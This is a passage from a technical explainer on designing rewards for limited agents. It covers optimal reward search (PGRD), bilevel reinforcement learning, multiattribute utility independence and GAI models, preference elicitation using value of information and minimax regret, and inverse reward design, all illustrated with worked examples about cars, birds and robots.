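4. It calculates how a small change in each weight would have changed the log-probability of that action: g = τ[∇Q(a) − Σ μ(b)∇Q(b)], summed over all actions b.
5. It updates a fading record of these effects, z ← βz + g, so that later objective rewards can also give credit to earlier choices.
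6. It changes the weights by α(rz − λθ), where α is the step size and λ pulls the weights towards zero. It then updates its memory and repeats.

For this kind of reward, ∇Q(a) is the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects to collect if it takes action a and then follows its plan. Suppose there is one feature, with a weight of zero, and the agent expects to collect 2 units of it after action A and none after B. The agent then chooses each action half the time. If it picks A, g = 2 − 1 = 1 (taking τ = 1). If an objective reward of 1 follows and α = 0.1, the weight rises to 0.1, ignoring earlier choices. The probability of choosing A next time is then about 55%.

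Under certain conditions, including a fixed model and λ above zero, PGRD converges to a stable point, typically a local optimum. The experiments, however, used a λ of zero and capped the weights instead, and in two of them the agent's model changed as it learned.

| Agent's weakness | Reward features | Result of adapting the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plans fewer than 6 steps ahead | Either one for every observation-action pair, or recency and eating | Near-optimal at every depth with the first set; with the second, optimal only from depth 3 |
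| Model leaves out the corridor walls | One for every observation-action pair | Eventually optimal, but learning took over 10 times as long |
| Can't see distant worms | Recency and eating | Better at every depth, though only slightly without planning |
| Can't plan far enough to control a robot arm | Objective reward, joint angles and speeds, height of the tip | Better than the fixed objective reward |

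The second row illustrates a more general result. Sorg and colleagues prove that with a feature for every observation-action pair, some reward can produce any policy the agent could follow without planning, however bad its model. To make the agent score action a at observation o as C(o,a), the designer sets

R(o,a) = C(o,a) − γ Σ T(o′|o,a) max C(o′,a′),

where T gives the model's probabilities for the next observation o′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The second term cancels whatever the model predicts about the future. A reward can therefore correct for a bad model, but that correction depends on the model's particular errors.

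Searching for a reward also takes computing time that the agent could use for planning. Bratman and colleagues compared agents with equal time per decision. In a small version of the worm world, agents that learned a reward did better when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, agents did better by planning further ahead with the objective reward. In the board game Othello, learning a reward nearly doubled the computing time at the most demanding setting, but the agents still scored higher than ordinary planners given the same time.

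### When the agent improves

A reward that compensates for an agent's weakness may cause mistakes once the weakness is gone. Suppose staying in lane is always worth 5, while changing lanes is worth 2 in heavy traffic and 9 in light traffic. A car should then change lanes only in light traffic, but its model overestimates the value of changing by 8, so it always changes. The designer corrects this by penalising lane changes by 8. If an engineer later fixes the model but leaves the penalty in place, the car will value changing at only 1 in light traffic and will stay in lane when it should change.

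| Model | Penalty | Estimate for changing, heavy traffic | Estimate for changing, light traffic | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 10 | 17 | Always changes |
| Wrong | 8 | 2 | 9 | Chooses correctly |
| Correct | 8 | −6 | 1 | Never changes |
| Correct | 0 | 2 | 9 | Chooses correctly |

With the better model and the old penalty, the car loses 4 units each time it stays in its lane in light traffic. If the designer had kept the user's utility as the reward, the car would have driven badly at first and correctly after its model was repaired. The same problem could arise with Sorg's fishing agent, because a reward that steers it towards worms suits a short life but could keep a longer-lived agent from learning to fish.

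The planning-depth experiment doesn't test this directly, because Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each depth instead of giving a far-sighted bird a reward tuned for a short-sighted one. But some of their terms should cause less trouble than a fixed penalty. The penalty for wrong predictions nearly disappears if the bird's model becomes accurate, while the recency term would keep sending a bird with a good memory back to places it visited long ago. A designer compensating for a weakness should therefore try to use a term that measures that weakness.

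Keeping the user's utility doesn't guarantee steady improvement either. When the bird couldn't see distant worms, planning with the objective reward made it do worse than not planning, because more planning led it to rely more on a bad model.

Researchers now call this two-level search bilevel reinforcement learning. *From Data to Rewards* (2025) describes an outer loop that adjusts the reward to improve some objective and an inner loop that learns a policy under that reward. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the outer objective is how well the policy generalises beyond its training environments. With that objective, even an agent that optimises perfectly in training could benefit from a different reward, because the final aim is to do well in other environments. This supports choosing a reward by the behaviour it produces.

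The method doesn't confirm that a weak agent's reward will mislead a stronger one, because it assumes that the agent finds the best policy for each reward. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) makes the same assumption. The problem is to find a good reward for an agent that already optimises well, which leaves open what happens when a limited agent improves.

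There is a good case for giving a tuned reward to a limited agent whose abilities will stay the same. If the agent will be upgraded, the designer should keep the user's utility as a separate score and repeat the search after each upgrade. Either way, the designer has to know that utility first, and an error in it will affect the score of every candidate reward. Sorg describes a designer who rewards a car for arriving and penalises it for crashing, then finds it driving on the hard shoulder because the reward didn't discourage that. Searching for a better reward wouldn't help, because the designer's score doesn't penalise driving on the shoulder either.

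## How can independence assumptions reduce the number of assessments?

Whichever reward a designer chooses, someone must first work out the user's utility. That can take one assessment for each combination of features, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as features are added. A car with six actions and ten possible observations has 60 action-observation pairs at each step, which gives about 6 × 10^17 possible histories over ten steps. A reward on the whole history needs an expected utility for each of these, which would take about 19 billion years at one assessment per second.

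Designers avoid assessing every combination of features by assuming that the user's judgement of some features doesn't depend on others. They can then assess a few combinations and calculate the rest.

### Storing numbers instead of a ranking

People find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to put a number on either. But in *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that no agent in a complex environment could store its values as a ranking of everything its user cares about. If 150 features matter, he calculates, the ranking needs at least 2^300 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe.

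Storing numbers takes only about 300 entries, two for each feature, because the agent can add the numbers to get the value of a combination. It can't add positions in a ranking. Someone may rank a window seat above a free lunch and a free lunch above a newspaper, but we can't tell from that ranking whether they would prefer the lunch and the newspaper together to the window seat.

2^300 seems too high because it includes impossible combinations, such as a bowl that is both upright and spilled. If a description can include one value of each feature or leave the feature out, there are 3^150 descriptions, or about 4 × 10^71, which is still far too many to store.

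Assuming independence reduces the number of assessments only if the value of a combination is usually the sum of the values of its parts. When it isn't, Pollock's agent stores a separate entry for the combination, which overrides the sum. If most combinations needed their own entry, the list of numbers would be about as long as the ranking.

### What one assessment asks of a person

The usual way to express preferences as numbers is the standard gamble, which Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) describe in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*. The assessor gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. To value an outcome x in between, the assessor offers a choice between x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The utility u(x) is the value of p at which the person is indifferent between the two.

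In the lane example, the passenger's penalty was 1,000 units for a collision and 5 for taking the slow lane. A passenger with these penalties is indifferent between taking the slow lane for certain and a gamble with a 99.5% chance of a safe trip in the fast lane and a 0.5% chance of a collision. If the passenger had answered 99% instead of 99.5%, the slow-lane penalty would be 10 units. Few people could say with confidence which answer is theirs, even though answering 99% doubles the slow-lane penalty.

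The question is even harder when outcomes have many features. With ten features, the passenger has to keep three ten-part outcomes in mind. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, report that people can meaningfully compare outcomes on no more than five or six attributes. A designer therefore wants to ask fewer questions and include fewer features in each one.

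### Surrogate features

Shapiro and Gervasio describe basing the reward on a few surrogate features instead of the whole history. Suppose the passenger cares only about the fishbowl and about arriving on time. Over a ten-step trip, the car can count its hard manoeuvres, from 0 to 10, and sort its delay into one of five bands. The designer then has only 11 × 5 = 55 situations to assess.

The surrogates must still pass the test for structural alignment by screening off the rest of the history from the user's utility. The count of manoeuvres may well fail this test, because water keeps moving after the car has steadied. Suppose two hard manoeuvres cause a spill 2% of the time if they are far apart and 10% of the time if one immediately follows the other. If a spill reduces utility by 60 units, the expected losses are 1.2 and 6 units. A reward based on the count alone is the same for both trips,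 so the car has no incentive to space its manoeuvres out. The designer can fix this by adding a yes-or-no feature for manoeuvres in quick succession, which raises the number of assessments to at most 110.

Each two-valued surrogate the designer adds can double the size of the table, and ten of them give 1,024 combinations. To reduce the number of assessments further, the designer has to look at how the user's preferences over different features relate to one another.

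### Which judgements depend on which

The weakest useful assumption is preferential independence. A feature is preferentially independent of the others if the user ranks its values in the same order whatever values the others take. For example, a passenger might always prefer being on time to being late, whether or not the fishbowl spills. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013) point out in *UCP-Networks* that this assumption doesn't settle trade-offs. If the passenger also always prefers a full fishbowl to a spilled one, we know the best and worst outcomes, but not whether they would rather be late with a full fishbowl or on time with a spilled one.

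A stronger independence assumption also requires that the user's trade-offs among any set of features stay the same whatever values the other features take. According to *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015), an additive function can then represent the user's ranking of outcomes. But this result applies only when outcomes are certain, and an agent usually has to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes.

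*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives an example where additive utilities preserve a person's ranking of outcomes but change whether they would take a gamble. The person values being healthy and wealthy at 5, healthy only at 2, wealthy only at 1, and neither at 0. Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would give the same ranking and be additive, since 2 + 1 = 3. Under the original utilities, an even chance of both or neither is worth 2.5, so the person would prefer it to the certainty of health alone, which is worth 2. Under the additive utilities, the gamble is worth only 1.5, so they would prefer health alone.

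Utility independence extends the idea to gambles. A feature is utility independent of the rest if the user's choices between gambles on that feature stay the same whatever fixed values the other features take. To test this, the assessor repeats a standard gamble with the other features changed and checks that the probability p stays the same. For example, a passenger might be indifferent between arriving ten minutes late for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of arriving thirty minutes late. If the answer is still 70% after a spill, the passenger's judgement of lateness doesn't seem to depend on the fish. But the answer could change if the passenger has a flight to catch. If the gate closes five minutes after the planned arrival, ten minutes late is as bad as thirty, so the passenger would take the gamble at any chance of being on time.

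Additive independence is an even stronger condition. It requires the user to be indifferent between any two gambles that give each feature the same probabilities, regardless of how the features are combined. The preferences of the person in Bacchus and Grove's example violate this condition. If health and wealth are independent and each has a probability of one half, the expected utility is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 2. An even chance of both or neither leaves those probabilities unchanged but has an expected utility of 2.5. The person therefore prefers the second gamble, and a sum of separate terms for health and wealth cannot represent that preference.

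### Adding and multiplying

If the features are additively independent, utility has the form

U(y) = k₁u₁(y₁) + k₂u₂(y₂) + … + kₙuₙ(yₙ).

Each uᵢ scores one feature from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best. The weight kᵢ is the utility of an outcome in which feature i is at its best and every other feature is at its worst. The assessor can find each weight with one standard gamble. If every feature has only two values, the designer needs only these weights.

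If every group of features is utility independent of the rest, but the features are not additively independent, utility has a multiplicative form. Keeney and Raiffa, in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, write it as

1 + K × U(y) = (1 + Kk₁u₁(y₁)) × (1 + Kk₂u₂(y₂)) × … × (1 + Kkₙuₙ(yₙ)).

The assessor can calculate the constant K from the weights, because K makes the utility of the best outcome equal 1. The multiplicative form therefore needs no more assessments than the additive one. In the health and wealth example, dividing by 5 gives weights of 0.4 and 0.2, and K is 5 because (1 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 6 = 1 + 5.

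The sum of the weights also shows which form applies. If they sum to 1, utility is additive. If they sum to less than 1, as they do here, the features are worth more together than apart. If they sum to more than 1, the features partly replace one another.

*Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) shows that utility independence for every group of features follows from only as many assumptions as there are features. With ten features, that means ten assumptions instead of a separate check for each of the 1,022 groups that leave at least one feature out. Each assumption involves either a trade-off between two features or gambles on one, so Keeney expects that people can judge whether the assumptions fit their own case. The assessor has to pick the right assumptions, though, because Bacchus and Grove note that if each single feature is merely utility independent of the rest, the formula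 may need a separate constant for every group of features.

Decision analysts have used these methods on real problems. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* sketches an application with six attributes for the development of Mexico City's airport. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, assessed utility functions with ten attributes for members of a consulting firm, covering their personal, professional and financial goals. These cases suggest that a patient professional can complete the assessment, but not that a carmaker could do it for every passenger.

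The multiplicative form can't combine positive and negative interactions between features. Multiplying out the formula gives each pair of features an interaction of K × kᵢ × kⱼ, and the single constant K is either positive for every pair or negative for every pair. The formula therefore doesn't fit a user who wants health and wealth together but finds that two other pleasures spoil each other.

### Ice cream after a pickle

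Pollock describes someone who wants a dish of vanilla ice cream. A friend offers them one if they eat a dill pickle first. The plan achieves the goal, but ice cream is worth much less right after a pickle.

Suppose ice cream is worth 6 units alone, a pickle is worth 1 alone, and the two together are worth only 2. If the alternative is a biscuit worth 4, an agent that adds the separate values expects 7 from the friend's offer of both and accepts it. The person then gets 2 units instead of 4.

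One extra term repairs this:

U = 6 × (ice cream) + 1 × (pickle) − 5 × (both),

where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it isn't. The repaired sum gives 2 for the friend's offer, so the agent takes the biscuit. The designer needed one more assessment, the value of the combination, to find the missing −5. Pollock's agent reaches the same answer by storing the 2 directly and letting it override the sum.

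Interactions can overlap. Suppose coffee alone is worth 2, and ice cream with coffee is worth 9, one more than the sum of their separate values. To value ice cream, pickles and coffee together, Pollock adds the stored values of ice cream with pickles (2) and ice cream with coffee (9), then subtracts the value of ice cream alone (6) because it was counted twice. This gives 2 + 9 − 6 = 5. Adding the separate values and the joint terms gives the same result, 6 + 1 + 2 − 5 + 1 = 5. Both calculations assume that pickles and coffee don't affect each other and that there is no additional interaction among all three.

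### Generalized additive independence

The repaired function is an example of generalized additive independence, or GAI. Under GAI, utility is a sum of terms, each of which depends on a small group of features, and the groups may overlap:

U(y) = f₁(group 1) + f₂(group 2) + … + fₘ(group m).

Fishburn introduced the model in 1967 under another name. Bacchus and Grove state the matching condition on preferences. The user must be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities within every group, even if they link the groups differently. Additive utility is the special case in which every group contains one feature.

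GAI can also handle cases where preferential independence fails. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) mentions the familiar example of a diner whose choice between red and white wine depends on the main course. A GAI model can represent this preference with a single term for wine and main course together.

The saving depends on how the groups overlap. If ten two-valued features are arranged in a line and each interacts only with its neighbours, there are nine neighbouring pairs, each with four combinations.

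| Assumption about ten two-valued features | What the designer fills in | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| None | One entry for each combination | 1,024 |
| GAI, with nine neighbouring pairs | Nine tables of four entries | 36 |
| Multiplicative | Ten weights, from which K follows | 10 |
| Additive | Ten weights | 10 |

With 20 features, the full table would have more than a million entries, the chain would have 76 and the additive form would have 20. The shorter chain has 36 entries but needs only 19 assessments. If the designer picks a default outcome and gives it a utility of zero, they only need to assess the ten outcomes that differ from the default in one feature and the nine that differ in two neighbouring features. They can then calculate every other utility by adding and subtracting, as in the ice cream example.

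Braziunas and Boutilier tested their method on a larger problem, in which customers rent a car described by 26 variables, with 61,917,364,224 possible configurations. The GAI model has 13 groups of at most five variables each, and only 378 parameters. The test doesn't show whether real customers' preferences have this structure, because the researchers started with the groups already defined and simulated the customers' answers. They say that methods for finding the groups are of primary importance.

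### Drawing the groups

A graph can help a designer find the groups. In Bacchus and Grove's graph, each point is a feature, and a line joins two features if the user cares how they are combined when all the others are held fixed. They prove that such a graph exists for every utility function. The designer finds the sets of points that are all joined to one another, leaving out any set contained in a larger one, and each remaining set becomes one term. Ten features joined in a chain give the nine pairs in the table.

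The graph may not show all of the structure. If three features interact in pairs but never all three at once, the graph is a triangle, and the designer reads off one term for all three. With ten binary features that interact only in pairs, but in every possible pair, the designer would read off a single table of 1,024 entries, although 45 tables of four entries would be enough.

In GAI networks, from Gonzales and Perny, each point is a group of features, and lines join groups that share a feature. UCP-networks, from Boutilier and colleagues, use arrows between single features. Each feature gets one term, which depends on that feature and its parents, the features with arrows pointing to it. UCP-networks also require that, once the parents' values are fixed, the user ranks the feature's values in the same order whatever values the other features take.

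This makes the best outcome easy to find, because the agent can work down the network from the top, choosing the best value of each feature given its parents. In the pickle example, the arrow runs from ice cream to pickle. The person always prefers to have ice cream, and whether they want a pickle depends on whether they are having ice cream. The agent chooses ice cream and then no pickle, which gives the highest value, 6. The network is valid because the 6 units for ice cream exceed the 5 units that choosing it can take away from the pickle term.

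Some utilities don't fit these independence assumptions. Suppose a diner values steak with red wine at 9, steak with white at 1, fish with red at 2 and fish with white at 8. The preferred wine depends on the dish and the preferred dish depends on the wine, so neither feature can be placed before the other. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with these numbers and suggest merging the two features into one with four values. This works well as long as the merged features stay small.

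### Asking about one group at a time

If the utility is additive, we can ask the user for each term separately, because each term describes how the user feels about one feature. GAI terms have no such meaning on their own, as Braziunas and Boutilier explain, because utility can move between terms that share a feature.

The ice cream example has one term for pickle and ice cream and another for ice cream and coffee. The 6 units for ice cream can go in either term. If the designer puts them in the coffee term, the pickle term gives 0 for ice cream alone and 1 for a pickle alone. Somebody reading only the pickle term would conclude that the person prefers pickles to ice cream, though total utility is unchanged.

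Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by fixing default values. To assess one group, the assessor sets every other feature that shares a term with the group to its default, then offers the user standard gambles over the group alone. The user can ignore the remaining features because they can't affect the answer. For example, to assess pickle and ice cream, the assessor would say that there is no coffee and ask nothing about the weather.

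This puts each group on its own scale from 0 to 1. To put the groups on a common scale, the user has to judge two full outcomes per group, one with the group at its best and one with it at its worst, with all other features at their defaults. The rental problem would need 26 of these harder judgements, or half as many if the default is also the worst outcome.

### From the user's utility to the agent's reward

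The reward is the user's expected utility given what the agent registers. Additive utility makes this easier to calculate because, as Bacchus and Grove point out, the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. An engineer therefore needs the probability of a spill and the probability of lateness, but not the probability that both happen on the same trip. With GAI, the engineer needs joint probabilities only within each group. The multiplicative form needs just as few judgements from the user as the additive form, but it generally doesn't simplify the calculation in a comparable way.

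But an additive utility doesn't guarantee an additive reward. In the lane example, the passenger's utility is the sum of two penalties, but the risk of a collision depends on the gap and the lane together, so moving to the slow lane raises the reward by 13 units when the gap is short and lowers it by 4.7 when the gap is long.

If the reward is the sum of one term for the gap and one for the lane, moving over is worth the same at every gap. Averaging the two cases makes it worth 4.15, so the car always uses the slow lane. The passenger then averages −6.1 instead of −3.75, which is no better than with the car that couldn't sense the gap. The four freeway rewards were also sums of single features, so none of them could score a manoeuvre differently depending on the gap. A designer should therefore check for interactions both in what the user values and in how the surrogates predict it.

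### Finding a false assumption

The assessor can test any pair of two-valued features for interaction by comparing two gambles, with the other features held at their defaults. One gamble offers an even chance of both features or neither, and the other offers an even chance of only the first feature or only the second. A user with an additive utility is indifferent between them. In the pickle example, the first gamble is worth (2 + 0) / 2 = 1 and the second is worth (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5. The difference of 2.5 is half the size of the interaction term missing from the additive utility, so the test also measures the interaction.

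Testing features in pairs can miss an interaction that appears only when three features come together. A passenger on the phone might be able to hear the caller over music or an open window, but not over both. Ten features form 45 pairs, which is a manageable number to test, but they also form 120 groups of three and many more larger groups. Testing them all would take as many assessments as filling in the full table.

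The designer can instead fit the simple model and then check it by asking about randomly chosen combinations that weren't used to fit it. If the model is badly wrong about 10% of combinations, 30 checks will miss the problem only about 4% of the time. If it is wrong about 1% of them, 30 checks will miss it 74% of the time. Random checks will therefore miss most rare interactions, including dangerous ones. People also answer the same question slightly differently on different days, which makes it hard to tell a small interaction from inconsistency in the user's answers.

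Leaving out a term doesn't always change which option is best. Boutilier and colleagues give a bound based on the missing term's range, the difference between its highest and lowest values. If the best option according to the remaining terms leads every other option by at least that range, it remains best when the missing term is included. The missing pickle term ranges from −5 to 0. An additive agent values the friend's offer at 7, so it can safely accept only if the alternative is worth 2 or less. The alternative was a biscuit worth 4, and the agent chose wrongly. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* argues for using the simple forms as approximations when the assumptions fail, and the bound shows when that is safe for a particular choice.

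If several terms are missing, their ranges add up, so small errors can combine into a large one. For example, suppose a car can give ten kinds of spoken update, each worth 1 unit to the passenger, but every pair of updates causes 0.3 units of annoyance. The gamble test for one pair would show a difference of only 0.15, which an assessor could easily dismiss as an inconsistent answer. An additive agent gives all ten updates and expects a utility of 10. There are 45 pairs, so the passenger actually gets 10 − 13.5 = −3.5, which is worse than silence. The best choice is four updates, worth 4 − 1.8 = 2.2.

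The agent makes this mistake because it looks for the combination with the highest predicted value, which is where the model most overrates features that partly replace one another. Random checks would often fall on trips with about five updates, where the additive model predicts 5 and the true value is 2. Asking the passenger about the single combination that the model rates highest would reveal a far larger error, because the model predicts 10 and the true value is −3.5.

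## How can a designer ask only the questions that affect the choice?

The passenger in the lane example might struggle to say whether their penalty for the slow lane is 5 units or 10, but the difference doesn't matter for this car. With a short gap, as before, moving over is better if the penalty is below 18. With a long gap, staying loses 0.5 and moving over loses 0.2 plus the penalty, so staying is better if the penalty is above 0.3. Any penalty between 0.3 and 18 leads to the same driving.

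The designer can therefore ask two yes-or-no questions instead of looking for an exact number. Would the passenger take the slow lane to avoid a 1.8% chance of a collision? Would they accept a 0.03% chance of a collision to avoid the slow lane? If both answers are yes, the designer knows how the car should drive.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that a designer can also ignore the utility of any outcome that can't happen in the situation at hand. Some other utilities affect the decision so little that they aren't worth asking about.

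### What an answer is worth

To weigh the cost of a question against its benefit, the designer has to estimate how much the answer will improve the decision. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, do this with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the utility functions the user might have. They learn the prior from other people who faced the same decision. The value of a yes-or-no question is then

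The expected value of asking a yes-or-no question is P(yes) × (expected utility of the best choice after a yes) + P(no) × (expected utility of the best choice after a no) − (expected utility of the best choice now).

Suppose the slow-lane penalty is 5 with 70% probability and 25 with 30% probability. With a short gap, moving over is worth −13 on average and staying is worth −20, so the car moves over if the designer doesn't ask. If the passenger says the penalty is 25, the car stays instead, which is 7 units better than moving over. The question is worth 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 units per short gap and nothing for long gaps, because there the car stays in lane whatever the answer. If answering annoys the passenger by 3 units, the designer should ask only if the car will meet at least two short gaps.

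Chajewska and colleagues use standard gambles, but they ask one yes-or-no question about an outcome and then usually move on to a different outcome, instead of changing the probability until the user is indifferent. They prove that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent under the prior, the most valuable question about an outcome is always at a point where two strategies are equally good, like the penalty of 18 in the lane example. Their program therefore only has to compare a short list of questions. It looks one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together.

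The program stops asking questions when the expected loss is small enough. To estimate this loss, it draws possible utility functions from its current distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how much worse the recommended strategy would be.

They tested this on prenatal diagnosis. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, or neither, and then decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests increase the risk of miscarriage, but the riskier one is more accurate and available earlier. Doctors had been recommending testing to all women over 35, although the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

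The model had 108 outcomes, and the researchers had the utilities of 51 women from an earlier study. They learned the prior from four fifths of the women and tested the program on the rest. With a looser stopping threshold, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale where the best outcome is 1 and the worst is 0. With a tighter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was 0.001 to 0.015. The questions were fairly easy to answer because the probabilities were usually far from the point where the woman would be indifferent.

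Some recommendations were poor despite these averages. The largest loss was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the tighter one. The test also used recorded utilities, so it doesn't show how well the program would work with a tired or confused patient.

A designer can stop asking questions too early if the prior gives too little weight to the user's true utility. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 1% chance that the slow-lane penalty is 25. The expected loss from not asking is then 0.07 units per short gap, which may be below the stopping threshold. But a passenger whose penalty is 25 loses 7 units at each short gap. If the prior gives the passenger's true utility zero probability, no number of answers can correct the prior.

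### Choosing without a prior

A designer with no data from similar users can use minimax regret, which requires only a set of utilities that are still possible. The regret of a choice under one of these utilities is how much worse that choice is than the best one under the same utility. The designer finds each choice's largest regret across the set and picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

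With a short gap and a penalty of either 5 or 25, the values and regrets are as follows.

| Choice | Penalty 5 | Penalty 25 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move over | −7 (regret 0) | −27 (regret 7) | 7 |
| Stay in lane | −20 (regret 13) | −20 (regret 0) | 13 |

The car should move over. If it can choose at random, it can do better by moving over 65% of the time, which limits its expected regret to 4.55 under either penalty.

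A more familiar cautious rule, maximin, picks the choice with the best worst case. Here it would keep the car in its lane, because −20 is better than −27. That seems too pessimistic, since it risks losing 13 units to avoid losing 7.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to rewards for sequences of decisions. Let r be a list of rewards, one for each combination of state and action, and let f be a list of how often a policy uses each combination, with later uses counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of each reward times its frequency, written r·f. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is

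min over f of [max over r and g of (r·g − r·f)],

where g is any rival policy. We can think of this as a game in which the designer picks a policy, and an opponent then picks the possible reward and the rival policy that make it look worst.

The method starts with an upper and lower limit on each reward. It asks the designer whether a reward is above the midpoint between its limits, so each answer halves the gap. To choose which reward to ask about, it scores each one by multiplying its gap by how often the designer's policy or the opponent's policy uses the combination that reward applies to, whichever is more. Suppose the reward for driving through a flood has a gap of 40 units, but the policy that meets floods more often does so with a frequency of only 0.01. That reward scores 0.4. A reward with a gap of only 5 units and a frequency of 2 scores 10, so the method asks about it first.

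In 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this method brought the worst-case regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. It found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50, but needed the rest to prove that the policy was good. It removed only about 32% of the total uncertainty about the rewards. A simpler method that always asked about the widest gap removed about 84% but reduced regret more slowly, because many of its answers had little effect on the choice of policy.

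The savings were larger in a problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, which had 900 state-action combinations. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. On average, the method asked about only 12% of the combinations, while a version based on maximin asked about 68%. Regan and Boutilier approximated the worst-case regret here because exact calculation is practical only for small problems. The approximation can be too low, so a result of zero no longer proves that the policy is optimal. However, the policy's actual loss, which they could measure because they knew the true reward, also fell almost to zero.

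Braziunas and Boutilier used minimax regret to choose the questions for their car-rental problem, which has 378 parameters. Fewer than 40 questions reduced the worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.05, averaged over 20 simulated customers. Most of this reduction came from questions about one small group of features at a time, though reducing the regret to zero also required questions about complete cars. Asking which of two options the customer prefers worked well for about the first ten questions. The program needed about a second between questions, so a customer could use it in real time.

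The simulated users in both studies always answered correctly. A real user's mistake can lead to a bad choice, because minimax regret permanently discards any utility that conflicts with an answer. Suppose a passenger whose penalty is 25 mistakenly says they would take the slow lane to avoid a 1.8% chance of a collision. The designer concludes that the penalty is below 18, so the regret from moving over at a short gap appears to be zero. The designer stops asking questions, and the passenger loses 7 units at every short gap.

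A user may also misunderstand what a reward is. A passenger asked how bad a short gap is might include the crash it could lead to, and the reward for crashing would then count the crash again. Regan and Boutilier leave this problem open but suggest asking people to compare whole sequences of events.

The guarantee also fails if the designer has ruled out the form of the true utility. In the pickle example, once an additive model has learned the separate values of ice cream and a pickle, no uncertainty remains. The calculated regret of recommending both is therefore zero, although the person would be better off with the biscuit. As with the spoken updates, asking about the recommended option before acting would reveal that a term is missing.

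### Side effects the user forgot to mention

Sometimes the designer knows the main goal but not which side effects the user would mind. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) apply minimax regret to this problem. Their agent asks the user about side effects of plans it might choose.

| Route | Minutes | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Farm track | 12 | Scratches the paint |
| Quiet street | 15 | Wakes the neighbours |
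| Main road | 20 | None |
| Shallow river crossing | 25 | Soaks the brakes |

The car never needs to ask about soaking the brakes, because the main road is faster and has no side effects. If it can ask only one question and has to avoid any side effect the user hasn't approved, it should ask about the paint. If the user says no, the car takes the main road, which is at most 5 minutes slower than the best acceptable route. If it asked about the neighbours instead and the user said no, it could lose 8 minutes, because the user might have accepted scratched paint.

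Finding every plan that might turn out to be best can take too long. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) tried this method on a set of small grid worlds, letting it ask about two features at a time. It solved none of them within the limit of 30 minutes each. However, they gave it no prior information about which side effects were acceptable. A designer who could rule some out in advance would give it fewer plans to consider.

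The agent can ask only about side effects it can represent. If its model doesn't include noise, the quiet street appears harmless, and the car will take it without asking.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who has already written a reward has provided some information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the designer's true reward and not as a definition of it. They assume the designer had particular training environments in mind and chose a reward that would work well there. In their model,

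P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the true value of the behaviour the written reward produces in the training environment. A larger β means that the designer is better at writing rewards. The agent combines this with a prior over true rewards, using Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose a robot in training can take a six-step dirt path or a four-step path that crosses two squares of grass. Each step subtracts 1 from a path's value. The designer can write a reward that makes the robot avoid the grass or one that makes it take the shorter path. If the designer dislikes grass, each grass square subtracts another 3, so the dirt path has a value of −6 and the grass path −10. If the designer doesn't mind grass, the values are −6 and −4. With β = 1, a designer who dislikes grass would write the grass-avoiding reward about 98% of the time, and one who doesn't mind it would do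 so about 12% of the time. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to these two designers and receives the grass-avoiding reward, it should then assign a probability of about 89% to the designer disliking grass.

Suppose the robot meets lava, which was not in the training environment. The written reward doesn't penalise lava, but even a designer who wanted the robot to avoid lava would have had no reason to add a penalty for it. The written reward therefore doesn't change the robot's belief about how bad lava is.

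The robot also needs to plan cautiously. Suppose each step reduces its reward by 1, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that crossing a square of lava reduces it by another 10. A four-step route through one lava square then has an expected reward of −6, and an eight-step detour has a reward of −8, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −14 with −8 and takes the detour.

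In simulations of this kind, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their method did substantially better than following the written reward literally. In some versions, the robot had no lava detector but still avoided lava by reasoning from raw sensor readings. In another, two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave conflicting readings for a square, one indicating grass and the other the target. The robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

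The calculation takes a lot of compute because the agent has to consider the other rewards the designer could have written and plan the behaviour each would produce. One approximation treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training, and uses more demonstrations when the agent trusts the designer more.

This method can reduce the number of questions because the agent has good reason to ask about lava but not about grass. A cautious agent that doesn't ask might also avoid harmless new terrain, such as snow.

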